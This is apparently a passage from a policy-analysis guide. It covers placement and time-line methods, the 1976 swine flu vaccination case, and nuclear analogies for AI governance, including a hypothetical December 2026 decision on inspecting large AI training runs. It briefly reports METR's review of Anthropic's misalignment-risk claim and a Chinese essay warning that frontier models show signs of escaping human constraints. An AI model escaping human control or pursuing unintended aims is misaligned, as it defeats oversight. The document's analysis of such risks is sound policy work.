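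In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer could have had the vaccine made at once and set a public trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a given size. State officials who doubted the threat told Neustadt and Fineberg that their states could have planned and vaccinated within two months of such an outbreak. But two months is a long time in a flu epidemic, so the trigger might have failed if an epidemic had come. Kilbourne, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, still defended immediate vaccination, arguing that it followed from what science could offer in an unprecedented situation.

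The chapter also explains why Alexander's question is useful where odds and bets fail. Many of the doctors thought it unprofessional to put numbers on a personal judgement, especially in front of laymen, and Sencer was proud of having refused. Answering Alexander's question requires evidence instead of a number, and the answer gives later reviewers something to check. When Ford reviewed the programme in the summer, his advisers could tell him only that a pandemic was still possible, as it had been in March. If they had written down in March that a summer without new cases would count against going ahead, he would have had a reason to reconsider.

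### Placing people

For placement, staff make a dated list of the large public events of a person's lifetime, then add personal facts (family, schooling, where they grew up) and the person's career. They look at the person's age and position at the time of each event, and use this to refine what Donato calls the "starting stereotype". An official who thought of Ronald Reagan as an elderly conservative might have doubted that his admiration for Franklin Roosevelt was sincere. The admiration is easier to believe when the official considers that Reagan was a struggling young man in the Great Depression.

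Neustadt and May give Frances Perkins and Mary Anderson as an example of two people who should have got on. Perkins was Roosevelt's secretary of labor, and Anderson had run the department's Women's Bureau under earlier presidents. Both were women who had spent their careers on the problems of working people. They look less alike on a time-line, which is filled in here from their biographies.

| Date | Frances Perkins | Mary Anderson |
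|---|---|---|
| 1889 | At school in Massachusetts, aged nine | Emigrates from Sweden at 16 and goes into domestic service |
| About 1900 | Studies at Mount Holyoke, a women's college | Stitches shoes in a Chicago factory and leads her union local |
| 1911: the Triangle factory fire kills 146 garment workers in New York | Sees the fire and goes on to investigate factory safety | Organizes women workers for the Women's Trade Union League |
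| 1920: women win the vote nationwide | Sits on New York's industrial commission | Becomes the first director of the Women's Bureau |
| 1929: the stock market crashes | Runs New York's labor department for Governor Roosevelt | Begins serving under her third Republican president |
| 1933: the New Deal begins | Becomes secretary of labor | Stays at the Women's Bureau, now under Perkins |

Perkins came to labour questions as an educated reformer and Anderson as a worker. Someone preparing for their first meeting might have guessed that Anderson would expect Perkins to champion her bureau but find an administrator with the whole department to run. The two did not get along, and Neustadt and May attribute this largely to their difference in class.

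Everyone already knows how the example ended, and the same table would have explained a close alliance between the two women just as well, since both came out of the pre-war campaigns for safer factories and shorter hours. Because the placement fits either outcome, it can suggest what to ask Anderson but cannot predict what she will do.

### Placing organizations

For an organization, staff put its founding, turning points, budgets and habits on the time-line. Neustadt and May surveyed former students, who said they had found this procedure the most useful, perhaps because few would have thought of it themselves.

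The CDC of 1976 had grown out of a wartime unit that controlled malaria around military bases in the South. Popovic and Snider (2006), in *60 Years of Progress*, credit its founder, Joseph Mountin, with seeing that it could build national work on answering the states' calls for help. It became the Communicable Disease Center in 1946, when it was obscure and far from Washington. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, it persuaded Congress and the states to give it money and powers largely by offering expert advice and rapid help in outbreaks. It took on polio in 1955 and influenza in 1957. In the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, however, the government had a dismal record of getting vaccine to people in time.

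The CDC's remit kept growing, and *Epidemiological surveillance* records that it was renamed the Center for Disease Control in 1970 to reflect new work on chronic disease, smoking and accidents. Its budget was less secure, because it depended on grants for particular programmes and the Nixon and Ford administrations preferred to give the states money to spend as they chose. Sencer had been director since 1966, and Koplan (2011) recalls in *In Memoriam* that Sencer made a point of knowing almost everyone who worked there. He also chose the members of the vaccine committee, and his staff served it.

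An official in Washington who had this history on one page in March 1976 could reasonably have guessed that the agency would want to act early, having seen vaccine arrive late twice, and that the committee's agreement would not be an independent opinion. The official could also have guessed that an agency used to helping the states with outbreaks might struggle to run a national campaign. It did struggle, printing some 60 million consent forms before Congress required an outside commission to review them, and then stapling on an extra page instead of starting again. But its surveillance was better than anything before it, which was how the CDC detected the link with Guillain-Barré syndrome.

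### Is placement just stereotyping?

Neustadt and May admit that placement is a refined kind of stereotyping. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018), a philosophy article, considers several accounts of what is wrong with stereotyping. One is that people apply an inaccurate picture of a group and assume that all its members are alike. Placement reduces this risk by adding facts about the individual, but inferring a person's outlook from those facts still depends on generalizations, such as how factory workers feel about college graduates.

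The facts you gather about a person can also leave out what matters. A *Who's Who* entry for Martin Luther King would have listed a prominent middle-class family, a doctorate and a Nobel Prize, but not what segregation had meant to him. Even Lyndon Johnson, who was unusually good at placing people, could not understand why King opposed the Vietnam War.

The swine flu case is a clearer warning. The budget office's health examiners had, in effect, placed the CDC. They knew it was short of money, had expected it since the first newspaper reports to come in "crying doom", and suspected a "cooked-up job". So they questioned the cost estimates and never uncovered anything like Alexander's doubt. But they seem to have been wrong about the CDC's motive. Its staff told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had expected nothing but trouble, with people angry about shortages if a pandemic came and public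 money wasted if it didn't. They went ahead because they believed in preventing disease.

Neustadt and May argue in their defence that officials will guess about other people anyway, and that the usual guess is worse. Most officials assume that the other person thinks as they do, and turn hostile when that person does something unexpected. Both governments did this in the brigade affair. Brzezinski's staff looked for a deliberate Soviet challenge, and the Soviets, who could reasonably assume that American leaders knew what they were doing, had reason to look for a hidden purpose behind the fuss. People can at least check a guess that is based on dates.

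This is a good defence as long as the guess remains a hypothesis. The examiners treated theirs as a finding and stopped looking because of it. It would help to ask Alexander's question about the placement itself, in this case what the CDC would have to do to show that it was not after money. Nobody has shown that guesses based on placement are more accurate than guesses made without it.

### An hour or several days

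You can use the Goldberg rule, odds and bets, and Alexander's question during a meeting. Asking takes minutes, though staff may need an afternoon to answer Alexander's question properly. An hour is probably enough to draw up a one-page time-line from memory and press cuttings, or to make a rough placement of one person from a published biography.

A full issue history takes days or longer, because it depends on old files and retired officials. In 1979 the intelligence agencies needed until late September to finish one. Placing an organization properly also takes days, because its habits are rarely written down and someone has to ask about them. Staff with only an hour should spend part of it listing the dates they cannot fill in and telephoning someone who held the job before.

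## How to test comparisons between AI and earlier technologies

The heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, have suggested modeling AI governance on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Their suggestion is one form of the nuclear analogy, the use of nuclear technology, its history or its governance as a guide to AI.

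### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. They fall into four problem areas. Some study the years around the first atomic bomb, when scientists and governments did not yet know how to control it. Others borrow from Cold War strategy. A third group designs international institutions and agreements, often with the IAEA in mind, and the last looks at how governments regulate dangerous domestic industries such as nuclear power.

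These works mostly agree on the similarities between AI and nuclear technology. Both came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to the balance of power and could cause harm on a global scale. The works also agree on many differences. AI is software and changes very fast, private companies lead its development, and inspectors would find it hard to monitor. There is also no shared view of its danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

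Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where the differences are large. It supplies concepts. Strategists have adapted mutual assured destruction, for example, to suggest that rival powers could deter each other from a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. It also supplies warnings, such as the Soviet spies who got into the Manhattan Project. Their success suggests that an AI company that leaves safety work until last should not count on secrecy to protect its lead. The analogy also widens the range of options, because American officials in 1946 seriously considered handing their most important weapon to an international body.

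This is a good defence of the analogy as a research tool. But a warning is only useful if the cause of the old failure is present in the new case, so someone still has to compare the two cases. The sample may also be biased in the analogy's favour, since Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage enough with a nuclear case. Writers who think the comparison is worthless were less likely to be included.

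### Critics and rival analogues

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that nuclear controls work like an export cartel. A cartel needs something that outsiders can't get elsewhere, and AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken them to China, Chinese firms may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. They also point out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. They would rather learn from bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

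In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the economy over decades as organizations adapt. They would rather make society resilient to misuse than restrict access to powerful models.

The electricity analogue needs its own list of differences. Electricity spread only as fast as people could build power stations and string wires, but anyone can download a published AI model in hours. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a factory with a model must still reorganize around it. This argument is strong for productivity but weaker for hacking, because a hacker can use a model without reorganizing anything.

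In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that the right model depends on the kind of AI. A nuclear-style agency might suit systems that pose grave risks, cost a great deal to build and depend on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. The internet's looser governance might suit systems that pose little risk. Dangerous systems that are cheap to build are more like genetic engineering, where researchers themselves paused some experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on rules. Encryption is mainly a warning, because the US government tried and failed to stop the spread of open-source encryption software.

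Vermeer's approach is the most useful of these for officials because they never have to decide what AI in general is like. A hospital's scheduling software may resemble electricity, while training the most powerful models may resemble a different technology.

### A decision for December 2026

Suppose the US government is considering whether to propose an international agency to inspect the largest AI training runs. In a training run, a company uses thousands of chips, often for weeks or months, to produce a new model. The lists below are this reference's own illustration of the procedures.

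The idea dates from mid-2023, so staff should first ask what has changed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 22 September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international oversight body. Four days later, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

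Two recent assessments also belong on the first sheet. In December Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated that the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American downloadable model was about six months behind. In October METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended aims was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited.

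| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Washington and Beijing have agreed to a dialogue and a safety channel | Has the dialogue met, and did anyone raise inspection? | Beijing would see the agency as a limit on both countries |
| 21 governments and the European Commission are open to an oversight body | Would the United States or China let foreign inspectors into its data centres? | Wide support would put pressure on whichever of them refused |
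| The best downloadable model is Chinese and about three months behind | Could inspectors find a run that someone had hidden or split between sites? | The largest runs produce the most dangerous models |
| METR thinks the risk from Anthropic's models was low in July, mainly because of their limited abilities | How long will that reason hold? | There is time to build an agency before anyone needs it |
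| President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" | Would he accept inspection of American companies? | The companies would cooperate |

Outsiders may not know whether the dialogue has met, but the White House does. Its staff could move that item to Known with one telephone call.

If the agency inspected only American companies, Raschka's figure implies that within about three months people might be able to download a Chinese model as capable as the one inspected. The figure compares released models, and the companies keep stronger ones to themselves, so the real gap is probably longer. Even so, China would have to take part, and inspectors would have to inspect a model before its release, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

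Foreign inspectors might be able to confirm where a large training run is taking place and how many chips it uses, but METR's review suggests that they could not certify that the resulting model is safe. Anthropic had given its reviewers material that it withheld from the public, and METR still called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Foreign inspectors would probably see less than those reviewers did.

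Experts disagree on whether even the smaller task is possible. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, opposed global control of AI in RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026).

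A modest objective fits these lists best: each government should know about the other's largest training runs before the resulting models come out.

### Two nuclear analogues

People who talk about nuclear-style control of AI may have either of two different cases in mind. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. The IAEA, founded in 1957, had the much smaller job of promoting peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checking that countries did not divert its help to weapons.

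| Analogue | Likenesses to AI in 2026 | Differences from AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States was ahead and its main rival was trying to catch up; the two distrusted each other; the plan needed inspectors on national soil; leading scientists had raised the alarm | Only the United States had the bomb, while Chinese AI is months behind; governments ran the programmes, not companies; two ruined cities had shown the danger; the authority would have owned plants as well as inspecting them |
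| IAEA, 1957 | Both leading powers already had the technology; it had valuable civilian uses; the agency checked activities that others owned | Inspectors did not enter the leading powers' weapons plants; they could count nuclear material, while a trained model is easy to copy; the agency had reactors and expertise to offer; nuclear programmes took years |

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain what was wrong with Baruch's terms. An earlier American draft put less emphasis on punishment and, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, depended on cooperation with the Soviet Union. Baruch added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also wanted Soviet resources surveyed first, before the United States gave up anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden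 U.S. veto", since the Americans could learn what the Soviets had and then stop. The Soviet counterproposal was one-sided in the other direction, because it required the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months of taking effect, when only the United States had any.

Two explanations of the failure lead to different advice. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), as Hatz summarises them, stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The lesson for AI would be to offer fairer terms. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", because the two powers' interests conflicted around the world and both were negotiating largely for propaganda by mid-1946. If they are right, fairer terms were necessary but would not have been enough.

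The IAEA is a more encouraging precedent, but much of what people admire about it came after its founding. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a tacit partnership between the superpowers, with serious negotiations starting in 1965. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the treaty's core bargain was that countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, they received access to peaceful nuclear technology under IAEA safeguards and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament.

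Nuclear weapons spread less widely than people had feared. President Kennedy thought 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, one of which gave them up. He also notes that the American programme to share peaceful nuclear technology, which helped create the IAEA, probably sped up the spread of weapons as well as producing many of the later controls.

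### Which differences change the choice

The most important difference from the IAEA is which countries the agency would inspect. The 1968 treaty required countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection but exempted the American and Soviet arsenals. The largest AI training runs take place mostly in the United States and China, so an AI agency would have to start with two countries that the nuclear system exempted. Although its sponsors call it an IAEA for AI, the proposal is closer to Baruch's in this respect.

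Repeating Baruch's order of steps would therefore be a mistake. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Beijing could easily see a survey of its data centres as a way to measure how well the restrictions are working. An American proposal would have to open American sites before Chinese ones, or at least at the same time.

Governments can require companies to admit inspectors, so the role of private companies changes the choice less than it first seems, but Washington would have to be willing to impose that requirement. A president who tells foreign leaders that he opposes robust regulation cannot credibly offer them inspection of American companies around the same time, and Beijing would have reason to suspect propaganda, as Moscow did in 1946.

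AI's status as a general-purpose technology hardly matters here, because the agency would leave nearly all uses of AI alone. Horowitz and Kahn's point about chips matters a great deal, because if developers can build dangerous models with fewer chips or with uncounted ones, inspecting the largest runs will miss those models. Other researchers in Hatz's review answer that chips are easier to inspect than code because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, though they concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium, which is radioactive.

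Based on these lists, the government should not propose a full agency this month. It could use the dialogue to offer Chinese officials a visit to an American data centre during a large training run, in exchange for a similar visit to a Chinese one. This would test the presumptions about access and Beijing's motives while giving up fairly little. It would carry some risk, because each side might learn things the other wanted to keep secret.

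The best argument for a bolder proposal is that the chance may not last. Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical plans can win wide support in a crisis, but the support is often fleeting. If the autumn of 2026 is such a moment, an exchange of visits could waste it. But the Americans of 1946 proposed an ambitious plan during their crisis, and it still failed. A failed proposal would also give opponents in both countries a reason not to try again.

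### Why the lists need dates

Hatz's review cites several works, published between 2021 and 2024, that identify the lack of shared alarm about AI as a difference from the nuclear case. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still listed this objection among the main criticisms of the IAEA model. Staff who copied the objection into a paper in December 2026 would be using old information.

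In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

American statements have changed less steadily. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he rejected robust regulation, and in the same remarks said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

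By December, the entry should record that both governments have publicly acknowledged serious dangers but have not agreed on what to do about them. An essay in a party journal is evidence of what Chinese leaders allow people to say, but it does not establish a policy on inspection. The difference may also deserve less weight than critics give it, because the Baruch Plan of 1946 failed even though the American and Soviet governments had both seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima.

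Another entry has changed in the opposite direction. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe thought that relations between the great powers were much less zero-sum than in the 1940s. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) now describes American and Chinese goals for the world order as fundamentally at odds. Raschka's figure of three months will also go out of date, probably faster than either of these entries, so staff should write the month next to every entry that depends on the state of the technology.

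### Placing the Chinese government

China's record with nuclear inspection fits on a short time-line.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1946 | China votes for the Baruch Plan, but under the Nationalist government that the Communists later overthrow |
| 1964 | The People's Republic tests its first bomb |
| 1968 | It stays out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regards as a superpower monopoly |
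| 1984 | It joins the IAEA |
| 1988 | It agrees to IAEA inspection of civilian sites that it selects |
| 1992 | It joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a recognised nuclear power |
| 2002 | It brings into force an agreement that gives the IAEA more information about its nuclear dealings with other countries |

A reader might guess from this that Beijing will refuse inspection that seems designed to keep it behind, but may accept a limited form, at sites it chooses, once it feels secure. It may also prefer a body it helped found. In Shanghai in July 2025, Beijing proposed a world organization for AI cooperation.

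The guess is weaker than it looks, because the other recognised nuclear powers also chose which civilian sites to open and kept inspectors away from their weapons. The time-line may describe how any nuclear power behaves, including the United States. The time-line is still a reason to offer an exchange of visits before proposing an agency, since Beijing has previously accepted inspection at selected sites.

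### What would change the answer

Staff should write down their answer to Alexander's question before the dialogue produces any new information.

The case for proposing an agency would be much stronger if China agreed to exchange visits and let American experts count the chips at a site during a run. It would also be stronger if METR or a similar group concluded that AI models' limited abilities no longer kept the risk low, since waiting would then be more dangerous. A speech by either president about the importance of safety should not count as strengthening the case.

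Other news should make the government drop the idea of an agency. For example, experienced inspectors in a trial might be unable to tell a large training run from ordinary computing, even with full access to the data centre. Or a downloadable model might match the best closed ones after a training run far too small for the agency to inspect. Advisers who favour an agency should say now whether either result would change their minds, and those who oppose it should say whether a successful visit to a Chinese data centre would change theirs.
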